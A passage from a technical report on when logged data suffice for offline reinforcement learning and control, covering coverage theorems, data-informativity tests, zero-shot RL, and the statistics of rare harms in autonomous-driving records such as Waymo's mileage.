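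Suppose a street runs from position 0 to position 1 and the learner describes values by straight lines. A straight line fits a delivery reward that rises steadily along the street. The designer then replaces that reward with a penalty of 1 between positions 0.4 and 0.6, in front of a school, and 0 elsewhere. If the records are spread evenly along the street, the straight line that best fits this penalty is flat, at 0.2, so the learner cannot tell the school from the rest of the street. The log may already contain thousands of records in front of the school, and collecting more evenly spread records would give the same flat line.

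The new reward breaks both realizability and Bellman completeness, even though the transitions and records are unchanged, because the values that the function class must represent include the reward.

Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability and all-policy coverage together are not enough for efficient offline learning, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their problems have two actions, a concentrability coefficient of at most 16 for every policy, and a class of only two functions that contains every policy's value function. Even so, any learner with fewer than about S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states, falls short of the best policy on at least one of the problems by a constant fraction of the largest possible return. If 90 yes-or-no features describe a state, S is 2⁹⁰ and S^(1/3) is about a billion.

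The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage, meaning that their data include states that no policy can reach and that the learner cannot identify. Records from these states create misleading correlations that hide how the reachable part of the environment works. In a second theorem, the data come from a mixture of policies, so they include no unreachable states, but the number of separate transitions needed is still either polynomial in S or exponential in the coefficient or the effective horizon.

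These theorems show that a log of a large environment can cover every policy well and still be inadequate for the task. They concern a single reward, so they don't show that changing the reward causes the inadequacy. Some structure can help. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends reward-free guarantees to kernel models, which use a measure of similarity to share information between states. But the designer has to assume that this structure fits the environment.

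### Relabelled rewards in simulated robots

In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) tested the idea with neural networks in their ExORL experiments. They collected data in simulated control tasks without using task rewards, relabelled it with various rewards, and trained a policy offline for each reward.

They compared nine ways of collecting data. One chose actions at random, and the other eight were exploration methods that sought out poorly predicted transitions, rarely visited states, or a varied set of skills. Each standard dataset had a million transitions. The five offline learners were behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions; CRR, CQL and TD3+BC, which have safeguards against relying on unrecorded actions; and TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learning method without these safeguards.

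For Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, one exploratory dataset nearly solved both standing and walking, although running remained further from the best known performance. The team also trained a robot only to stand, then used TD3 to learn standing, walking, running and flipping from its saved training data. Exploratory data gave scores 106% higher on average across the four tasks than this standing data. The choice of learner probably explains part of the gap, because TD3+BC was the strongest learner on data collected for a single task. But transfer to new tasks failed with all three learners tested on them.

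When the team replaced a quarter of the task-specific data with exploratory data, keeping the total at a million transitions, TD3 did nearly as well on new tasks as it did with exploratory data alone. For the courier firm, this suggests that a moderate share of varied driving could make the log useful for many more objectives. However, the experiments took place in a simulator, where a robot can fall over without doing any harm. Trying every speed on a real school street would expose children to the harm the firm wants to avoid.

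Even without a task reward, exploration methods visit some states more than others. The datasets Yarats and colleagues collected with such methods served several objectives well, but not all equally. With a simulated robot arm called Jaco, random actions produced better data than any of the eight exploration methods, which had driven the arm into positions outside its workspace. On Cheetah, a simulated running robot, no exploratory dataset brought the learners close to the best running policy, which Yarats and colleagues attribute to too little exploration of high-reward regions.

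### Training once for many rewards

In ExORL, each new reward still required a new training run. Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to avoid this by training once on data without rewards and then producing a policy for any new reward immediately. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*. The learner turns each state into a list of numbers φ(s), called features, and trains a family of policies, each for a reward of the form φ(s)·z, where z gives each feature a weight. Given a new reward r, the learner finds the z that minimises the average of (φ(s)·z − r(s))² over a dataset and uses the policy for that z.

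Such a learner is guaranteed to produce near-optimal policies only for rewards that are weighted sums of its features. If every feature is a linear function of position, the cost in front of the school is not such a sum, for the same reason as before. The fit also depends on how often each state appears in the dataset. If a cost of 1 applies to one record in a thousand, predicting a cost of 0 everywhere misses the whole objective but gives an average squared error of only 0.001.

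Jajoo and colleagues found that when a network learns features only by predicting the next state, the features of different states become more alike during training, so the network can represent a smaller set of rewards. Adding a penalty that keeps the features distinct prevented this. Their method also worked on data with low coverage, where earlier methods did poorly.

The choice of practice rewards also matters. Most methods draw them at random, but Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, raised performance by an average of 20% by deriving them from the dataset instead. So although the designer specifies no reward during training, the learner prepares for some rewards better than others.

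The designer must also be able to describe the new reward. Bagot and Lefort (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that current methods need a set of states labelled with their rewards. If the reward is a user's direct reaction, nobody can compute those labels beforehand, and the learner must find them by interacting with the user. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) tests zero-shot learners on locomotion, navigation, object manipulation and puzzles, with varying numbers of labelled samples describing each reward.

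Most of these tests use exploratory data. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses the ExORL data and two other sets of tasks. For each new reward, its method estimates the ratio of the best policy's occupancy to the data's frequencies and reweights the records accordingly, so here too the reward determines which records matter most.

In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2025) argues that real datasets are usually small and homogeneous. They come from a behaviour policy pursuing one task, and standard zero-shot learners overestimate the value of actions that policy did not take, whatever the new task is. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) shows the effect in a simulated maze, where smaller and less varied datasets led to higher predicted values, although the resulting policies all scored poorly. *Towards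 Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore tests its learner on a sample of only 100,000 transitions as well as on full datasets.

Pessimism about unrecorded actions helps if the dataset contains the information needed for the task. Jeen removed every leftward move from an exploratory maze dataset and tested whether learners could reach two different goals. The standard zero-shot learner overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither goal. A version that lowered the value of unrecorded actions for all tasks reached both, because the remaining moves contained a route to each.

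## Testing whether given data settle a given task

In Jeen's maze, a log with no leftward moves still contained enough information to reach both goals. General bounds on the number of records could not have shown this, because they must hold for the worst problem of a given size. But some classes of problem have an exact test for whether a particular log is enough. The tester lists every world that could have produced the records and checks whether one decision is right in all of them. If such a decision exists, the learner can make it without knowing which world is real. Otherwise, every learner fails in at least one of those worlds, as with worlds A and B in the harm log.

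### One controller for every possible system

Control engineers often fit a mathematical model to measurements of a machine, a step called system identification, and then design a controller for the model. Van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, worked out when measurements can support a controller without determining the model. They study linear systems,

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t),$$

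where x(t) is a list of n numbers describing the state, u(t) is a list of m inputs, and the matrices A and B are unknown. The controller is a matrix K that sets the inputs to u = Kx. The data are informative for an objective if a single K achieves it for every pair (A, B) that fits the records.

The data settle the task only if one controller works for every system consistent with them. Van Waarde and colleagues give an example with one state variable and one record, in which the state starts at 0, the input is 1 and the state ends at 1. B must therefore be 1, but A could be anything. Stabilising the system means bringing the state back towards zero from any starting point. If A is 1, the controller gain K must be between −2 and 0, and if A is −1, it must be between 0 and 2. An engineer who knew A could stabilise either system, but no K stabilises both.

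### Two goals for one steering record

Suppose the courier's van drifts from the centre of its lane. Let x be its distance from the centre in metres and u the steering correction, and suppose the next distance is ax + bu. In the only record, the van is 1 metre off centre, the driver applies a correction of −1, and the van ends up 0.5 metres off. Any values of a and b with a − b = 0.5 fit this record.

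If the goal is to bring the van back to the centre, the record is enough. With K = −1, the next distance is (a − b)x = 0.5x in all of these systems, so the distance halves at every step.

Suppose the goal is instead to minimise the sum of x² + u² over time, starting 1 metre off centre. This is linear quadratic regulation, in which the controller balances deviations against effort. The best K now differs between systems that are all consistent with the record.

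| Possible system | Best K | Lowest total cost | Total cost with K = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 0 (steering has no effect) | 0 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| a = 1.5, b = 1 | −1.09 | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| a = 2.5, b = 2 | −1.13 | 2.42 | 2.67 |

One more record can settle the question. If the van is 0.5 metres off centre, the driver does not steer, and the van ends up 0.75 metres off, the two records together give a = 1.5 and b = 1. But if the driver had again steered by the opposite of the distance, the second record would have given the same equation for a and b as the first.

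Van Waarde and colleagues prove the general versions of both results. Identifying a system requires the recorded pairs of state and input to span all n + m dimensions, which takes at least n + m records. Stabilising it requires the recorded states to span n dimensions and some combination of the recorded inputs to form a stabilising controller, which can take as few as n records. Optimal quadratic control requires identification, except in a special case where the system settles by itself, deviations are not penalised after the first step, and the best controller does nothing.

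The stabilising controller can work without a model because it reproduces responses whose results are already in the records. Optimisation also requires knowing what a slightly stronger or weaker correction would do. Stabilisation still requires a successful response in the records. If the driver's correction had left the van 1.2 metres off centre, K = −1 would make the error grow, and any other K would fail in some system that fits the record.

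In this example the safety goal needs less data than the efficiency goal, whereas in the harm log it needed far more. A safety goal is easy to learn from old records if one recorded way of acting is safe in every possible world, and hard if nobody took the safe action.

An engineer may also accept a controller that is good enough. *Data-driven parameterizations of suboptimal LQR and H2 controllers* (van Waarde and Mesbahi, 2019) requires the total cost from a given starting state to stay below a fixed limit. The steering record passes this test if the limit is 3, because K = −1 costs 2.67 in every possible system, but fails if the limit is 2.6. Meeting a fixed limit does not require identifying the system, but it becomes harder as the limit tightens. It also doesn't show how close the controller is to the best achievable cost. In the system where steering has no effect, a controller can meet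 a limit of 3 and still have twice the necessary cost.

In *On the sample complexity of stabilizing linear dynamical systems from data*, Werner and Peherstorfer (2022) consider systems whose states have many recorded coordinates but move in only n independent dimensions. They prove that if a stabilising controller exists, some set of n states is always enough to construct one, and that n − 1 states never are. In simulations, they stabilised fluid flow behind a cylinder with less data than they would have needed to learn a model of it.

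For the same objective, the data needed can also depend on what the controller can observe, which determines the available policies. Van Waarde and colleagues show that if the controller receives only some outputs of the system instead of the full state, even stabilisation requires enough data to identify the system, provided that the recorded inputs vary independently.

### Three routes and the option of staying home

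*What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact test for linear programmes, which choose the lowest-cost decision x from a set defined by linear constraints. The cost of a decision is c·x, where the designer knows only that the list of costs c lies in some set 𝒞. Each record gives the exact value of c·q for some list of weights q, which might pick out a single cost or the difference between two costs. A dataset is sufficient if its values determine the best decisions whichever costs in 𝒞 are true.

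If 𝒞 is convex and the costs can vary at least slightly in every direction, a dataset 𝒟 is sufficient exactly when

$$\operatorname{span}\{x-x' : x \text{ and } x' \text{ are each optimal for some costs in } \mathcal{C}\}\subseteq \operatorname{span}(\mathcal{D}).$$

The designer must be able to add and subtract the recorded values to get the cost difference between any two decisions that might be best. If one of these differences cannot be computed this way, the costs can change in a way that alters which of the two decisions is cheaper but leaves every recorded value the same.

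Suppose a courier must take route A, B or C. The log records that A costs 2 more than B and that C costs 3 more than B, but it doesn't record what any route costs by itself. B is therefore the cheapest route, whatever it costs. The difference between A and C follows from the other two differences, so recording it would add no information.

Now let the courier stay home at a cost of zero, and measure each route's cost after subtracting the value of making the delivery, so that costs can be negative. If B costs −1, the courier should take it. If B costs 1, the courier should stay home. The log is identical in both cases, because raising all three costs by the same amount leaves their differences unchanged. The log settles which route to take but not whether to travel at all. (Preference comparisons between a language model's answers are also difference data.)

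Recording more differences would not help, and the loss from a wrong choice has no limit. The same records are consistent with B costing 1,000, which would make travelling the wrong choice, and with B costing −1,000, which would make staying home the wrong choice. Bennouna and colleagues prove that if the possible costs are unrestricted and the dataset fails the test, every decision rule can lose an arbitrarily large amount. The differences are sufficient again if the firm already knows that every delivery is worth making, because staying home is then never best.

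The same test applies to the van's choice of policy if the designer knows the transitions but not the rewards. The decision is then an occupancy, the unknown rewards replace the costs, and linear constraints describe the possible occupancies. Compared with the careful policy, the hurried one spends 0.07 more of its time driving fast on the clear road, 0.33 more driving fast on the school street, and 0.40 less driving slowly on the school street. To choose between them, the designer needs only the sum of the three rewards weighted by these differences.

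Adding constraints to a task can increase the data it needs. *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) simulates an employer who hires 20 of 100 candidates and must choose all the interviews in advance. The employer predicts each candidate's value from grades and experience, with a known margin of error. For four increasingly wide margins, the smallest sufficient numbers of interviews were 8, 24, 31 and 52. With a cap on hires from each of several experience groups, they were 8, 28, 43 and 70. The cap left the employer fewer possible decisions but made more comparisons between candidates relevant.

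### Blackwell's ordering

The statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information without fixing a task. Under his 1953 ordering, as Bennouna and colleagues describe it, experiment P is at least as informative as experiment Q if the best decision rule based on P has an expected loss no higher than that of the best rule based on Q, for every loss function and every prior belief about the world. Equivalently, someone with only P's results could imitate Q's by adding random noise to them.

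This requirement is strict and leaves many pairs of datasets unranked. For example, the log of route differences settles which of the three routes is cheapest, but not whether to take A or stay home when those are the only options. A log that contains only the exact cost of A settles the second question but not the first, so neither log ranks above the other. A log with both kinds of record ranks above each.

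Blackwell's ordering is useful when the next objective is unknown, because a firm can replace a lower-ranked log with a higher-ranked one and lose nothing on any task. But the ordering only compares logs with each other, so even the higher-ranked log may be inadequate for the next task. Reward-free guarantees also cover many objectives at once but, unlike the ordering, specify how much data is enough for a stated tolerance.

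### Choosing what to add

If a dataset fails the test, the missing directions show what to measure next. Bennouna and colleagues find a smallest sufficient dataset in two stages, the first of which takes up steps 1 to 3:

1. Pick any costs that prior knowledge allows and find a best decision x₀ for them.
2. Search the other allowed costs for a best decision x whose difference from x₀ is not a combination of the differences found so far.
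3. Add x − x₀ to the list, and repeat step 2 until the search finds nothing new.
4. Choose the fewest permitted measurements that, together with prior knowledge, determine the cost of every difference on the list.

The three routes and staying home make four options, with three independent differences between them. The old log supplies two of these differences, and measuring the exact cost of any one route would supply the third.

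How much data the firm needs also depends on what it can measure. Two cost differences are enough to choose among three routes, but a firm that can measure only individual costs needs all three. Bennouna and colleagues apply the method to planning a subway line through a real neighbourhood in the United States, where engineers can study the building cost of one street segment at a time. When the initial cost estimates might be wrong by 7%, the engineers had to study only the segments on which plausible routes differed. When the estimates might be wrong by 99%, they had to study almost every segment, leaving out only those that could not affect the choice, such as segments that every possible route uses.

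The smallest supplement can be hard to compute. If old records already fix some combinations of costs and the firm can measure only individual costs, Bennouna and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known for every case. If the firm can measure any combination of costs, the problem becomes easy once the relevant differences are known. Ye, Amin and Özdağlar (2026) prove in *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization* that even counting the independent differences is NP-hard in general.

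Ye and colleagues also offer an easier test for data that already exist. A sufficient dataset must work for every cost list in 𝒞, but with the records in hand, the designer needs a decision only for the cost lists that fit them. A dataset is pointwise sufficient if all of those cost lists have the same best decisions. Suppose route A costs between 5 and 15, B and C each cost between 10 and 20, and the log gives only the cost of A. If that cost is 8, A must be the cheapest route, and the log is enough. If it is 12, B or C could be cheaper, so the log is not enough. Under standard conditions, a computer can check pointwise sufficiency efficiently.

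Ye and colleagues also build a set of measurements from past cost lists, adding a measurement only when the current set fails the pointwise test. After n past lists, the chance that the set fails on a new list from the same source is at most of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of independent differences that matter. With ten such differences and a thousand past lists, this is on the order of 1%.

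In control, an engineer can choose each new input after seeing the earlier results. *Beyond Persistent Excitation* (van Waarde, 2021) gives a rule for doing so. If the current state is not a linear combination of earlier states, any input adds information. Otherwise, the engineer finds a linear relation that all earlier records satisfy and chooses an input that violates it. In the steering record, the relation is u = −x, so any other correction is informative. If the inputs can drive the system to any state, the engineer can use this rule to identify A and B from exactly n + m records. A standard method that fixes all inputs in advance needs at least nm + n + m. With ten state variables and three inputs, that is 13 records instead of at least 43.

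A learner can also combine an old log with new experience when conditions have changed. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) gives a method for doing this in decision processes whose transitions are an unknown weighted mixture of known models. If the old records have poor coverage or the environment has changed too much, the method provably does no worse than ignoring them. If coverage is above a threshold and the change is small, the old records improve the guarantee, and the log need not be enormous. For the courier firm, a few supervised slow trips past the school could supply what the log lacks, while the old records continue to help with the rest of the route.

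### Noise and unknown structure

The results for exact data depend on which measurements were taken, but when the data are noisy, the number of repetitions also matters. Bennouna and colleagues prove that a sufficient dataset still leads to an optimal decision if the errors are small enough, but the permitted error depends on the true costs. In the route log, B's cost is 2 lower than A's, so an error of 1 in that difference does not change the choice. If B's cost were only 0.1 lower, the same error could reverse it.

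Noise affects the two steering goals differently. If the final distance in the record could be off by up to 0.1 metres, a − b lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and K = −1 still stabilises every possible system. But with the same possible error, a could still lie anywhere between 1.3 and 1.7 after the second record, so no single K is optimal for every system that fits the data. An engineer with noisy data can still aim for a cost below a fixed limit.

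Van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023), in *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, extend the tests to noisy data by assuming a known bound on the noise. *A New Noise Model for Data-driven Control* (2026) notes that exact conditions for stabilisation exist for one common type of bound, which limits the noise over the whole dataset. When the bound applies to each sample separately, only sufficient conditions are available, so a dataset that fails them may still be adequate.

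Reliable knowledge about a system rules out some possible worlds. Without such knowledge, stabilisation requires at least n records. According to *Experiment design using prior knowledge on controllability and stabilizability* (2025), knowing in advance that some controller can stabilise the system lowers this minimum to the smaller of n and m. *Weak and Strong Data Informativity with Structural Priors for System Analysis* (2026) develops tests that account for known constraints on A and B, and extends them to noisy data.

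The test for linear programmes assumes the designer knows the constraints. In the van's case, this means knowing the transitions, which an offline learner usually has to estimate from the same log. Bennouna and colleagues list uncertain constraints as an open problem, along with general nonlinear tasks and decisions that only need to be nearly optimal.

Passing a test also guarantees nothing about worlds the tester did not list. The steering record is enough to certify K = −1 for every linear system that fits it. But if the tyres slip when the van is far from the centre and the driver has to steer sharply, the real system is not linear, and the same controller could send the van off the road.

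## Rare harms and the number of observations they need

In the steering example, one well-chosen record could settle how the van responds, but to estimate how often an action leads to a rare outcome, an analyst has to count outcomes over many records of that action. The concentrability coefficient doesn't indicate how many records are needed, because it compares only how often states and actions occur, not what happened next.

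The clearest case is when the policy under study is the behaviour policy itself, whose coefficient is 1. Suppose each delivery round injures someone with probability 1 in 100,000, and the log holds 10,000 rounds. The chance that the log contains no injury is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90%. Adding "injury" to the model as a separate state leaves the coefficient at 1, because that state is as rare under the policy as it is in the records.

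### Counting harms instead of records

If the log contains no injury, the highest injury rate consistent with it at 95% confidence is the p that solves (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which is about 3 in 10,000, or thirty times the true rate. For n harmless rounds, the bound is roughly 3/n. A firm whose drivers were three times as dangerous would still have an injury-free log about 74% of the time, so an injury-free log would be weak evidence of which firm was safer.

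A log of n rounds contains np injuries on average, and the count typically varies by about √(np), so the relative error in the estimated rate is about 1/√(np). To get this error down to 10%, the firm needs a hundred injuries, which at this rate means 10 million rounds. If the injury were ten times rarer, the firm would need ten times as many rounds for the same precision, even with the same drivers, streets and coefficient.

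### How severity changes the answer

Whether an error of this size matters depends on what an injury costs. Suppose an injury costs B points and a round without one costs nothing. The variance of the cost is B²p(1 − p), which is at most pB², so the standard error of the average over n rounds is at most √(pB²/n). That is a good guide once the log contains several injuries. With fewer, a second source of error matters, because a single injury moves the average by B/n, and a log without injuries cannot exclude an average cost of a few times B/n. Leaving out constants, the total error is about

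$$\sqrt{\frac{pB^2}{n}} + \frac{B}{n}.$$

Bernstein's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, has the same two terms with constants attached. For the log of 10,000 rounds they are:

| Cost of an injury, B | True average cost per round | First term | Second term | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 | 0.0001 | 0.00013 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 32 | 100 | 132 |

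Suppose a round earns about 1 point and the designer tolerates an error of 0.1. The log is much larger than needed when B is 1, slightly too small when B is 1,000, and far too small when B is a million, where the designer would need about a billion rounds. In every row, the error is about 13 times the true loss from injuries. The log is adequate for B = 1 only because the injury rate hardly affects the score, and the designer knows no more about that rate than in the other two cases.

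Theorems that assume rewards between 0 and 1, such as those of Chen and colleagues, make severity easy to overlook. When B is a million, rescaling to that range turns the tolerance of 0.1 into one ten-millionth. A bound that ignores the variance then gives on the order of 10¹⁴ rounds, while a bound that uses the small variance of a rare event reduces this to the billion above.

A designer who instead keeps an ordinary-looking tolerance of 0.01 on the new scale accepts a loss of 10,000 points a round. That allows one extra injury in every hundred rounds, a thousand times the true rate. The theorem is still correct, but the severity of the harm now has to be accounted for in the choice of ε, which looks like a technical choice about precision. Criteria that judge a policy only by its worst outcomes depend even more heavily on the few records that contain those outcomes.

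### Judging a new policy from old records

So far the firm has only judged the policy that produced its log. Estimating how a different policy would perform from the same records is called off-policy evaluation. The classic method, importance weighting, gives each recorded episode a weight equal to the probability that the new policy π would have taken the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the behaviour policy π_b took them:

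$$w = \prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The average of weight times cost is correct on average, provided the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the new policy might take. But a few large weights can dominate the average. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of episodes if all the weights are the same and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest combined.

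Suppose each round passes ten schools, and couriers slow down at each one with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Under the new policy, they always slow down. Couriers slow down at all ten schools in only one round in 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so about ten of the 10,000 rounds are usable. Each of these has a weight of 1,024 and the rest have zero, which gives an effective sample size of about ten. If couriers slowed down nine times out of ten under the new policy, the effective sample size would be a little higher, at about 71.

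If the new policy also injures someone once in 100,000 rounds, the chance that any of the ten usable rounds contains an injury is about 1 in 10,000. The estimated injury rate is therefore almost always zero. If one of those rounds does contain an injury, the estimate is about one in ten.

The concentrability coefficient for this policy is at most about 2, because half of the records at each school show slow driving. It compares one step at a time, whereas the weights multiply over the whole round. If the risk at a school depends only on the van's speed there, the analyst can treat each school separately and use about 50,000 slow passes instead of ten slow rounds. This recovers most of the lost information about slow driving, but the data will probably still contain no injuries, since at one injury per million passes, the chance of none in 50,000 is about 95%.

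The effective sample size also ignores outcomes. For the couriers' own policy it is 10,000, whether or not anyone was hurt.

### How far a car must drive

Researchers have worked out these numbers most fully for driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fully autonomous car would need to drive to demonstrate its safety. They treated the 2013 accident rates for American drivers as known benchmarks and used 95% confidence throughout.

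| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the benchmark, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

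The figure of 8.8 billion miles comes from the same reasoning as the hundred injuries above. A 95% interval that extends 20% either side of the estimate requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, and Americans drive 8.8 billion miles for every 96 road deaths. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 400 years to cover that distance. Showing an improvement of 5% instead of 20% would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

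Google's fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. As this total grew, researchers could measure rarer harms. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a comparison at 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer crashes per mile with a reported injury than for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims at 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. By 56.7 million miles, researchers could compare eleven types of crash separately.

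The newest figures extend to serious injuries. The last two columns below follow from the reductions that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | about 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 |

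Three crashes are too few to estimate Waymo's rate of serious injuries precisely, but they are clearly fewer than the 58 expected with no reduction. Detecting a large difference takes far fewer observations than estimating either rate precisely. If the true reduction had been 20%, the expected count would have been about 46, and the same mileage could easily have been too little to show whether there was a reduction at all.

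An independent study also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. Companies must report scrapes that human drivers usually don't, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of each driverless crash from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Waymo's rate of crashes that met this test was 68% lower than that of human drivers. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the study covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

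Other companies publish little or no mileage, and no national rule requires them to, so this kind of comparison isn't possible for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead, but that doesn't measure how often crashes happen.

### What the mileage still cannot measure

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. This distance is just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million, so even a record with no deaths would not quite show that the cars cause as few deaths as human drivers.

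Dividing the data can leave too few observations to measure even more common harms. Over the 8.6 million miles Waymo has driven in Atlanta, the human benchmark predicts about two crashes with serious injury or death. Waymo reports none, a reduction of 100%, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have none about 15% of the time.

Combining data has a drawback when the system being measured keeps changing. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. In this report's terms, the records come from a series of behaviour policies, and the newest has the fewest miles. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, because its fleet has grown so fast, and that dividing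 the record by software version would weaken the statistics. Reimer and Waymo are both right, so the total is good evidence about the programme as a whole but weaker evidence about any one version, especially for the rarest harms.

### When the data contain the harm but training misses it

An ordinary training method can fail even on a log large enough to contain many crashes. A neural network learns by repeatedly averaging over records to estimate a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its parameters. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, consider the case where the effects of ordinary driving on this estimate cancel out on average, and only rare critical events carry information about safety. The ordinary records still add noise to the estimate, because each one pushes the network in some direction.

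They prove that leaving out the ordinary records keeps the estimate correct on average and never increases its variance. If individual ordinary and critical records make contributions of about the same size, an assumption they think is realistic early in training, the variance falls at least in proportion to the share of critical records. Under that assumption, when one record in a million is critical, the usual estimate has at least a million times the variance of the selective one.

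Both estimates use the same log, so the theorem is about learners more than data. But the better learner depends on identifying the critical records, and Liu and Feng warn that picking out the crashes is not enough. The learner also needs near misses, which show how a driver avoided a crash, and it should skip the uneventful minutes before a crash began. Anyone training driving policies from logs therefore needs a way to identify near misses.

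### Learning from near misses

Near misses may also reduce the number of observations needed to estimate a rate. Suppose one delivery round in 1,000 includes a near miss and one near miss in 100 becomes an injury, which gives the original rate of 1 in 100,000. A log of 10,000 rounds contains about ten near misses, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 30%. Ten are too few to estimate the fraction that become injuries, so that figure has to come from another source, such as national accident records.

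A firm that only wants to know which of two policies is safer does not need the second figure if it is the same for both. That assumption can easily be false. A slow van might pass pedestrians more closely than a fast one and still injure fewer of them, because it can stop in time. Counting close passes would then make the safer policy look more dangerous.

A more refined version estimates how dangerous each moment is. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, train a model to predict the probability that a safety-critical event will follow within a given time. Existing methods, they write, tend either to raise too many alarms or to overlook real danger. False alarms are hard to avoid when critical moments are rare. If one moment in 100,000 is critical, a detector that catches every critical moment and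 wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others still raises about a hundred false alarms for each real one. To address this, Bai and colleagues train the model in stages, increasing the share of rare events in the data at each stage. This makes better use of the rare events, but the model still needs them to learn from.

Regulators sometimes act on precursors to harm because waiting for the harm itself would be worse. On 11 November 2026, as Sataua reports, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three cars had entered a closed construction zone, and in a separate incident another had tried to get round police cars that were controlling traffic. Waymo says these incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Its published crash-rate comparison covers only surface streets because it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison there, so the favourable rates could not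 show whether the state's concern was justified.

### Adding assumptions to the count

Another shortcut is to estimate severe harms from mild ones. In Waymo's human benchmarks, there are about 5.6 crashes with serious injury or death for every hundred with any injury. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes overestimates the serious ones by a factor of about three, predicting about ten when there were about three. The comparison is rough because only the benchmark for all injuries is corrected for unreported crashes.

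Another vehicle could cause deaths but few serious injuries, and it would look safer than it is if researchers counted only the injuries. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together for this reason.

Engineers also know something about a car before it drives anywhere. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat the car as a complete unknown. It proposes asking instead how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already have.

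Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a car causes a tenth as many deaths per mile as human drivers, and believe that otherwise it causes three times as many. After 100 million miles without a death, their confidence should rise to 99.5%. Without those prior beliefs, they would need 275 million miles without a death just to show that the car is as safe as a human driver. If they had instead believed that the car was otherwise as dangerous as a human driver, their confidence would rise only to 96% after 100 million miles. Much of their final confidence comes from what they believed at the start, and the calculation assumes that neither the car nor the roads change along the way.

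### Simulating dangerous events on purpose

A simulator lets a tester produce dangerous situations as often as needed. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) sets out the problem formally. The tester chooses a safety measure f, such as the smallest gap to another vehicle, and a threshold γ. The quantity to estimate is the probability that f falls to γ or below when traffic conditions X follow a realistic distribution P₀:

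$$p_\gamma = P_0\big(f(X)\le\gamma\big).$$

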